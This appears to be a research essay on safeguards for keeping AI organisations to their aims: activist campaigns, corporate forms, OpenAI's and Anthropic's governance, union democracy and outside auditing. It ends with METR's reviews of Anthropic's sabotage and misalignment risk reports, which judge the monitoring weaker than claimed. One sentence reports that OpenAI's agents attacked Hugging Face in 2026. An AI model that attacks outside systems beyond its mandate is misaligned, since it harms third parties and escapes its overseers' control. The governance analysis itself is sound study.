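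The campaigners disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, while Stop AI's activists have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The publication Transformer expected non-violent but illegal protest to divide the campaigners further. One of them, Michael Trazzi, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in 2025 after finding a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist reported to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. Because they have separate names, PauseAI can say it isn't responsible for Stop AI, much as the Czech Rainbow Movement no longer had to answer for Nesehnutí after they split. But few people know either group, and the names are easy to confuse.

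### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

Critics of AI's present harms often argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then examined who had written with whom.

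Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random. Collaborations between fields depend on a few people. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the analysis, the share within one field rose to 91 per cent.

The division may be less sharp than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields. The 83 per cent figure exactly matches the separate figures for safety and ethics if one leaves these authors out or assigns each of them to one field, so it mostly describes authors who specialise in one field.

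Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. They had a language model score 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could receive that label for never mentioning the other field, and a study of bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The analysis found 32 papers that openly attacked the other field and 59 that tried to connect the two.

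Most of these researchers are therefore working separately rather than fighting. Neither field was founded to do the other's work, so this is not drift. It is still a missed opportunity, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about opaque models, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance. The two fields could work on those problems together without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

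### Whether AI safety should become a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would do more harm than good. Experts keep changing their minds about which policies would help, but a large movement cannot easily change its demands, because supporters see a change as betrayal. For example, a movement built around demanding a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been obsolete. People also cannot see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders would have no agreed measure to justify a new demand. Leicht expected more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement. He also thought that if funders built it, politicians would dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured.

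Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, takes the opposite view. A report it published in 2025 described AI safety advocacy as too slow, too dependent on experts and cut off from the public. Transformer's examples support this. Insiders helped to win President Biden's 2023 order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act, but President Trump revoked the order and the EU moved to delay and weaken the act. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, the Lab listed five things that a movement needs:

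- shared grievances
- an event that sets it off
- leaders with a compelling story
- money and networks
- a political opening

In June 2025 it thought that the grievances were scattered and that no such event had happened.

Leicht's prediction about outdated demands has not come true. The best-known campaigners ask for a halt to the development of superintelligence, a demand too broad to become obsolete when a new model appears. Company heads have even begun to discuss a slowdown. But a call to halt gives legislators very little guidance on what to put in a law. MIRI has tried to deal with this by having a small team draft an international agreement, so the details can change while the public demand stays the same.

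His prediction about other causes looks better. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun said that popular anger about AI in the United States had mostly taken the form of protests and votes against data centres. Someone had also thrown a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a campaigner from the Alliance for Secure AI says that many new state laws deal with immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children. But this does not show other causes taking over an AI safety movement, because the popular movement did not start with AI safety and many of the people in it were never worried about extinction. PauseAI is a more direct test, because it welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their concern about AI. Like the atheists, its members may agree on little else, so the group could divide if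 governments offered them something less than a pause.

Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which combines youth campaigning with work on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are less likely to lose focus, and the new state laws suggest that their issues win votes. But Leicht warns that politicians can satisfy a general wish for regulation without making dangerous AI safer. A law on children's chatbots could have that effect.

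Some campaigners have made it easier for critics to claim that public support is manufactured. ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, pays online creators to spread its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid video drew 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. The views show that the video reached people, but not that it persuaded them. Not all of the public concern is paid for, however. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that in 2026 a large bipartisan coalition signed an open letter in favour of restrictions on AI.

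The fight over state laws is the best test of how much public pressure can achieve. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation of AI, after an outcry that united Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren. A second attempt failed that autumn, when more than 290 state legislators signed letters against it. These results support Social Change Lab, since an alliance well beyond the usual experts defeated a powerful industry. But they also support Leicht, who noted that PauseAI contributed very little to the first victory compared with Bannon. Then in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Public pressure had twice stopped Congress from overriding the states, but the president could get around that almost as easily as he had revoked Biden's order.

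The event that the Lab was waiting for may have come in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. Coxon could draw that attention because he had worked at Anthropic, so his warning depended on the inside work that many campaigners distrust. It also depended on a public that was ready to listen, which MIRI and the other campaigners had spent three years trying to create.

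## Evidence on ownership and legal form as safeguards

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he could warn the public but could not overrule management, as owners and directors can. Some founders therefore try to protect an aim by deciding in advance who will own the company and what its directors must consider. Whether this works depends on who can enforce the aim and who can remove that person. It also matters whether anyone has ever used the arrangement to overrule a profitable decision, because a power that seems complete on paper may fail the first time using it would cost somebody money.

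### Foundations that own companies

Much of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners. The foundation's board votes the shares according to a charter. The company's managers and other shareholders cannot dismiss board members, but a state regulator supervises the board and can dismiss them for serious misconduct.

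Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Advocates often cite an estimate from the same group of researchers that about 60 per cent of such companies last forty years, compared with about 10 per cent of others. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies performed roughly as well financially as other listed Danish companies, so their longer horizon did not seem to lead to poor returns.

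Some of the difference in survival would probably exist without the foundations. A founder who permanently gives away a company is unusual, and may have run it cautiously long before the gift. The company has usually prospered for years before the gift, so it has already survived the period when most young firms fail. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and age, but they cannot measure the founder's character.

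A company can also survive for a long time without staying loyal to an aim. Most of these foundations exist to look after the company and give away some of its dividends, so their purpose seldom conflicts with commercial success. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, demanded changes after the company lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over. A foundation can therefore replace a board quickly, but this one did so to restore the company's position in the market.

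The Hershey Trust shows what can happen when an outsider enforces a trust's purpose. It controls the chocolate company Hershey for the benefit of a school for children from poor families. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would hurt the local community and persuaded a judge to halt it temporarily. The trustees then gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, and the largest shareholder was the trust itself. It is therefore doubtful that the attorney general helped the children the trust was meant to serve.

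### Microfinance lenders that became companies

Many microfinance lenders began as charities and later took on shareholders, so researchers can look for changes in whom they served. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied hundreds of lenders over eleven years and found that the industry's average loan had not grown and lenders had not moved towards cities. But lenders tended to make larger loans as their profits or costs per client rose. Bert D'Espallier and colleagues (2017) found that average loans grew at lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies.

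A lender can make larger loans and still serve the poor. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz pointed out in 2011 that a borrower who repays one small loan often qualifies for a bigger one, and that profits from better-off customers can pay for lending to poorer ones. To tell whether a lender has drifted, researchers need to know how poor its new borrowers are, and few lenders record this well.

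The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a charity in 1990 and became a company ten years later. In 2007 its shareholders sold 30 per cent of it on the stock market for about $450 million. A test based on loan size would have missed this case, because Compartamos still made small loans, mostly to poor women, but its interest rates were above 80 per cent a year before tax. Its defenders said the profits had paid for growth to more than 600,000 borrowers and would attract other investors to the business.

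Someone who cared about poor borrowers could have accepted high rates while Compartamos needed money to expand, but that reason weakened as profits outgrew the need. Before the sale, the founding charity and two investors with a development purpose owned about two-thirds of the lender. They had the votes to insist on lower rates and did not, so their good intentions were a poor safeguard once they stood to gain from the share price, even if the gains were for charitable purposes.

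### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. An ordinary company's directors work mainly for its shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the public benefit form lets directors also pursue a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. The law requires directors to balance all three but does not rank them.

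Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests; customers, employees and members of the public cannot. The shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. A board could therefore lawfully delay a product for safety reasons or release it. No Delaware court appears to have made a public benefit corporation give up a profitable decision for the sake of its mission.

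The available studies of directors' behaviour are discouraging, although none is about a company like these. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had published the social performance report their state required. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. The directors negotiated well for shareholders and often for themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else. A Delaware public benefit corporation might do better, because its directors are required to consider other interests, not just permitted to. But the difference may be small in practice, because there is so little risk of a successful lawsuit.

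A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, this takes a simple majority of the voting shares unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up the status in 2024, and this became widely known only when journalists found the records more than a year later.

### OpenAI's charity and the dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI had a stronger arrangement than this for its first years in business. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, its original charity kept control. The charity's board chose its own members, could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. OpenAI also capped those returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

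On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

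Critics of the design took this as proof that legal control is worthless against people who can leave and take the company's knowledge with them. Its defenders blame the directors, who had not prepared an explanation, a successor or a plan for the staff. Both have a point. A better case might have persuaded more employees, but directors who believe a product is dangerous may be unable to explain why in public. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and that it learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman but depended on him and his staff for the facts they needed to justify doing so.

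A law firm hired by the new board to review Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, rather than concerns about safety or finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The board published only a summary of the review, so outsiders could not verify much of this. Even if safety was not the cause, employees who could reverse a dismissal over honesty could probably also have reversed one over a delayed product, which would have cost them just as much.

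### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its parent charity's control of the company and leave the charity with a shareholding. Investors wanted the change and had made some of their promised funding conditional on a restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to block the change, because the law commits a charity's assets to its purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

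The attorneys general allowed a revised plan in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to more shares if the price rose far enough. OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
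- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- The company must give the attorneys general notice of important changes to its governance.

This is the best evidence in AI that an outside enforcer can change a profitable plan. It was also a compromise, since OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. The foundation's 26 per cent stake may become very valuable, but under the old rules the charity would have received everything above the cap. That difference matters most if AI produces enormous wealth, which is the future OpenAI said it was preparing for.

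Critics also doubted that the foundation would ever confront the company, because at first the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter. Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, which addresses one weakness of 2023, when the directors lacked information. The agreement also lets the committee delay a single release, which is a narrower power than dismissing a popular chief executive and easier to use. Management made the decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation does not show that the committee's power works.

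The conditions will last only as long as the attorneys general defend them. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, one observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both officials are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose in court. He had helped found the charity and given it about $38 million, and he argued that Altman and others had betrayed the terms of his gifts. Donors cannot usually sue a charity for changing course, so it was unusual for his case to reach trial. Musk was not a disinterested donor, however, because a victory would have damaged xAI's main competitor. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, which left open whether OpenAI had abandoned its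 purpose. Time limits are a particular problem for this kind of lawsuit because drift is gradual and a donor may have no obvious moment to object.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board, rather than a parent charity. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and is designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it added a special share for its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a listing, sets out five classes of share.

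| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
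| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

As Zinner explains, the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026, but one of its choices needs a further approval, so it can fill only three seats by itself. The founders choose the other three directors through the general vote. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, but must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of new appointments. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

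*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. Anthropic also consults them about changes to its safety policy and shows them its safety reports before releasing a model.

The founders hold their power as a group. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. A founder could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and keep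 the same say in the Class F vote.

### Who could change or dissolve the trust

Critics have asked for years whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do anything that shareholders opposed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details, and argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had disclosed "failsafe" provisions that allow changes without the trustees' consent if large enough majorities of shareholders agree. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then described it as slightly reassuring that the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024, contained nothing worse. It also reported that amending the parts about the trust required the support of at least 75 per cent of the board as well as a special shareholder vote.

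According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by October 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to cancel the trust's share without the trust's consent. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. For both accounts to be correct, that power would have to be in the agreement that governs the trust, which was still unpublished in October.

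The new share classes seem to have changed who could overrule the trustees. Outside investors could hardly assemble a large majority of the general vote while the founders hold half of it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would make the trust fairly secure against investors who want faster profits, but much less secure against the people who run Anthropic.

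How much this matters depends on what the trust is for. Anthropic says in its filing that the trust should help ensure a responsible balance between the company's goals. If the main threat to that balance is shareholder pressure, the founders and the trust protect each other, and a hostile investor would have to defeat both. The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, so they have less to gain from a high share price than most people in their position. Critics reply that the founders most need a check, because they believe Anthropic should lead the race to build powerful AI and could be wrong about that even if they wanted no money for themselves.

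Employees are especially important because they can defeat a board without a formal vote, as OpenAI's did in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some matters, and many of them own shares. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a dangerous model, the founders would need to win over the staff to reverse the decision. They had hired those employees, whose savings would fall with the share price. But many employees joined because they cared about safety, and some might support the trust, particularly if its directors explained their reasons better than OpenAI's did.

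### Seats, people and information

For part of 2026, the trust still had the power to choose a majority of the board but did not have one, because it was slow to fill a vacant seat. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

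The trust has mostly chosen people with business experience. In October the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 for the American government's AI institute. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. People who have run large organisations may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, and they can hire technical advisers. They would still need to recognise a danger that management had missed or played down.

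The trustees' independence also has limits. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He could not hold both posts, and nothing suggests that he favoured the company while a trustee. But a trustee who might one day want a well-paid job at Anthropic has a financial interest in its goodwill, even without owning shares. A ban on such moves for several years after a trustee leaves would be an easy remedy.

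The trust can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports in some circumstances, a source of information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Its directors can also demand the company's records, as any Delaware director can for a proper purpose. Neither right is much use to people who do not know what to ask for, and Bernanke and Hastings have other work. A few full-time investigators reporting to the trustees would probably increase the trust's real power more than another board seat would.

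Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have overruled a profitable decision. In February 2026, the trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with the change.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares began trading on 19 November, and that it and some existing shareholders had sold about $119.5 billion of stock. The trust kept its four board seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two of the other three directors and investors with preferred shares had elected one, but the founders now decide all three. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The listing therefore reduced investors' formal power, although many people had expected it to increase.

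The listing also made it far easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit and mission. When the company was private and worth $965 billion, a shareholder needed 2 per cent of its stock, or about $19 billion, to bring such a case. Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A safety charity could buy that many and sue. It would probably lose, because courts defer heavily to directors, but a case that survived the early stages could force Anthropic to reveal documents. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can sue on the same terms.

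*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the experts it consulted thought the company had wide leeway to judge its own benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Such costs could arise from Anthropic's contracts. The company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's shares carry no general vote, but resource dependence theory suggests that its influence could come through the contracts instead, which matters especially because Google is also a competitor.

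For now, the listing has given Anthropic more room to be cautious. The company expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, enough to cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026 even if a delayed model brought in nothing. Its later commitments are much larger, and it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing, so directors would find it easier to impose a long delay in 2027 than a few years later.

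## Evidence on internal democracy, planned endings and outside review

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so keeping the company to its aim depends on a few people continuing to care about that aim. An organisation can instead let its members replace its leaders, set a date for its closure, or let outsiders inspect its work and publish what they find.

### The printers' union and its two parties

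Michels thought elections would not stop leaders from making themselves irreplaceable. The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it for their book *Union Democracy* (1956), which AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes as an extended rebuttal of Michels. According to *The young Lipset on the iron law of oligarchy*, Lipset had become interested in the problem as a socialist student who wanted to know why left-wing governments often failed to carry out substantial reforms.

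In most American unions, one group of leaders held office until they retired or died. The printers had two permanent parties, which ran rival candidates for national office and criticised each other between elections. Sitting officers often lost. From the union's history and interviews with about 500 members in New York, Lipset and his colleagues identified several conditions that kept both parties alive:

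- Officers earned little more than working printers, and printing was a respected trade, so a defeated leader could return to it without much loss.
- Many printers worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's officers did not control, so an opposition could organise without the officers' help.
- Local branches were older than the national union and kept much of their independence.
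- Members had similar jobs and incomes, so neither party had much to fear if the other won.

Lipset recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1988) that the study could show how people with similar traits behaved differently in different surroundings, so temperament alone did not explain why printers were more democratic. But few other unions shared their circumstances, and the three researchers did not expect many to follow the printers' example.

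They also chose this union because it was exceptional, and a single exception can disprove an iron law without showing which conditions mattered most. Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin later compared several dozen American industrial unions and found that those with organised factions were more likely to be democratic. This suggests that a standing opposition can protect democracy even without the printers' way of life, although democratic rules may also have allowed the factions to survive.

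### Union branches that recovered a lost purpose

By the 1980s many American unions had largely stopped recruiting and spent their time handling existing members' grievances. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) asked why some branches had since returned to recruiting, often with confrontational campaigns. They interviewed organisers and staff in northern California and compared branches that had changed a lot with others that had changed little.

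The branches that changed most had been through a crisis that removed their old leaders. Their new leaders had experience in other movements and saw the unions' decline as a reason to work differently. The national union also pressed for change, and sometimes took direct control of a failing branch. Some members resisted because recruiting took staff time away from their own grievances, so these branches returned to an older purpose partly by overriding the members who funded them.

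A later chapter, *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018), gives members a larger role. It argues that democracy and militancy are the key to reform and that entrenched leaders tend to oppose both, though it draws partly on first-hand experience of union campaigns. Entrenched leaders are an obstacle in both accounts, and the main difference is over who can remove them. A national office that can remove branch leaders can rescue a branch that has lost its purpose, but it can also remove those who object when the national office itself drifts.

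### What active members did for the Sierra Club

*Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) compared the Sierra Club's 62 state or regional chapters and 343 local groups on how often officials and journalists sought their views, how far their members took part, and how much their volunteer leaders improved their skills. Groups with committed activists did better, as did groups that trained people and ran strong programmes. Money and a favourable local setting mattered less than many researchers would have expected. The club had about 12,500 leadership posts to fill, so it constantly had to find and train volunteers.

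*The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, by Han, Andrews and colleagues, is a related study of 226 local units in 2003. It found that units with more skilled and committed leaders had a greater political presence. It is hard to tell from either study whether good leaders made a group effective or an effective group attracted good leaders.

Neither study measured whether groups kept to their founding aims. Andrews and colleagues chose measures that could be compared across groups with different priorities, so a chapter that had abandoned conservation could still have scored well. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes Civic Associations Work*, the club's former president Lisa Renstrom says its investment in volunteer leaders was still producing results. That investment did not prevent the national organisation's later quarrels over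 its scope and its staff.

### Why the German Greens gave up rotation

The German Greens wanted to keep out career politicians, so they expected the deputies who entered parliament in 1983 to resign halfway through the four-year term. Each would hand over to a successor who had been working in the same office.

Most deputies left in 1985 as planned, but Petra Kelly, the best known of them, refused. Those who left had only just learned how parliament worked, and some had quarrelled with the successors waiting for their seats. Permanent staff became more important because they knew more than the new deputies, and journalists kept calling the politicians their readers recognised. Rotation did little to stop Joschka Fischer, the party's most successful career politician, who gave up his seat under the rule and was a minister in Hesse by the end of the year.

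The Greens soon let deputies serve a full term, and abandoned rotation after their defeat in 1990. Their later decisions in government, such as supporting the bombing of Yugoslavia, do not show that rotation would have kept them loyal to their principles, because the faction that wanted to govern also wanted to end rotation in order to have experienced deputies. The printers had a better way to keep leaders replaceable, because members could remove bad officers and keep good ones.

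### Whether members protect the founding aim

Elections protect a founding aim only while the voters still hold it. In 2004, candidates who wanted the Sierra Club to campaign for lower immigration ran for its board, and outside groups urged sympathisers to join and vote for them. They lost heavily after the club's leaders warned of a takeover. In Britain, supporters of hunting joined the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals to try to end its opposition to hunting with dogs. A High Court judge held in 2001 that the society could in principle keep such people out. That power protects the aim from a hostile campaign, but leaders could also use it to exclude honest critics.

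The printers' union avoided most of this problem because it existed to help its own members. But current members' interests could still differ from those of future ones. In 1974 its New York branch let newspapers automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for existing printers. This served those printers well but left very little work for anyone who might have joined later.

An AI safety organisation exists mainly to benefit people who will never join it. If its staff controlled the votes, they might protect their jobs or shares, as OpenAI's employees may have done when they forced Sam Altman's return in 2023. Giving donors the votes would make the organisation depend on them even more than it already does. Committed volunteers could still be useful as members, because they would have less to gain from a change than paid staff and could demand a public explanation. An organisation could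 also require two votes, a year apart, before changing its aim. This would give objectors time to make their case, but it would also delay justified changes.

### Foundations that planned to close

A closing date removes one cause of goal displacement, since leaders who know their organisation will close have less reason to put its survival first. The American industrialist John M. Olin thought the Ford Foundation had taken up causes its founders would have disliked, so he wanted his own foundation to spend its money within a generation of his death. It closed in 2005, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on conservative scholarship and legal work that he would have approved of.

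The Olin Foundation was also influential. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that federal judges made more conservative rulings in economic cases after attending an economics course that the foundation helped fund. But people who had known Olin or shared his politics ran the foundation, and they might have been just as loyal to his aims without a deadline for closing it.

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund helped build nearly 5,000 schools for black children in the rural South. Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder compared children with different access to these schools and found that the programme raised attendance, literacy and years of schooling. However, the fund stopped building schools in 1932, sixteen years before it closed, and turned to fellowships, health and race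 relations. Its officers thought that southern states should pay for their own schools, and its Sears shares had lost much of their value. The shift was probably justified, but it shows that a foundation with a deadline can still change what it works on.

Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the businessman Chuck Feeney, gave away about $8 billion before its planned closure in 2020. Duke University researchers, who followed its last years with its cooperation, described practical problems such as keeping staff who needed to find other jobs and preparing charities to manage without its grants. The deadline also did not settle what Feeney wanted, and Atlantic's chief executive left in 2011 amid disagreement about its direction.

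These evaluations are more useful for learning how to close a foundation than for judging whether closing prevents drift. Nobody has compared rates of drift in similar foundations with and without deadlines. The Gates Foundation, which plans to close in 2045, will be a much larger case, but it will not provide a comparison group.

A campaign can also agree to close when it reaches its goal. Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, shut in early 2016, within a year of the Supreme Court decision it had worked for. AI safety has no equivalent moment of victory, and a fixed closing date could arrive when the danger is greatest. A deadline might even create a new temptation, because staff who know their charity will close in two years will be looking for their next employer, which in this field may well be an AI company.

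### What makes an outside reviewer independent

A reviewer needs access to the evidence, the freedom to publish an unfavourable verdict, and pay that does not depend on the verdict. The strongest evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors became far more truthful under new rules on who chose, paid and checked them. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Plants often paid less than proper measurements cost, so an auditor who measured honestly would have struggled to make money. The experiment's flat fee was high enough to cover the work.

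The same researchers later arranged for government inspectors to visit a random group of Gujarat plants much more often than usual. Average pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst offenders, and most of the extra visits went to plants it was unlikely to punish. More inspections are therefore not enough if nothing happens after an inspector finds a problem.

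Evidence from finance supports the concern about pay. In 1970 the rating agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging companies too.

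Inspecting the reviewers seems to help too. American regulators check the work of foreign accountants who audit companies listed in the United States, but some countries have refused to let them in. Phillip Lamoreaux found that accountants whom the regulators could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

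### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR meets the condition on pay because it takes no funding from AI companies. Its access and freedom to publish have varied between reviews. In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on the risks from its models' misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with reviews by its own staff and by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy.

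METR has found serious faults in later reports. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

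The October review covered the risk that a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that this risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

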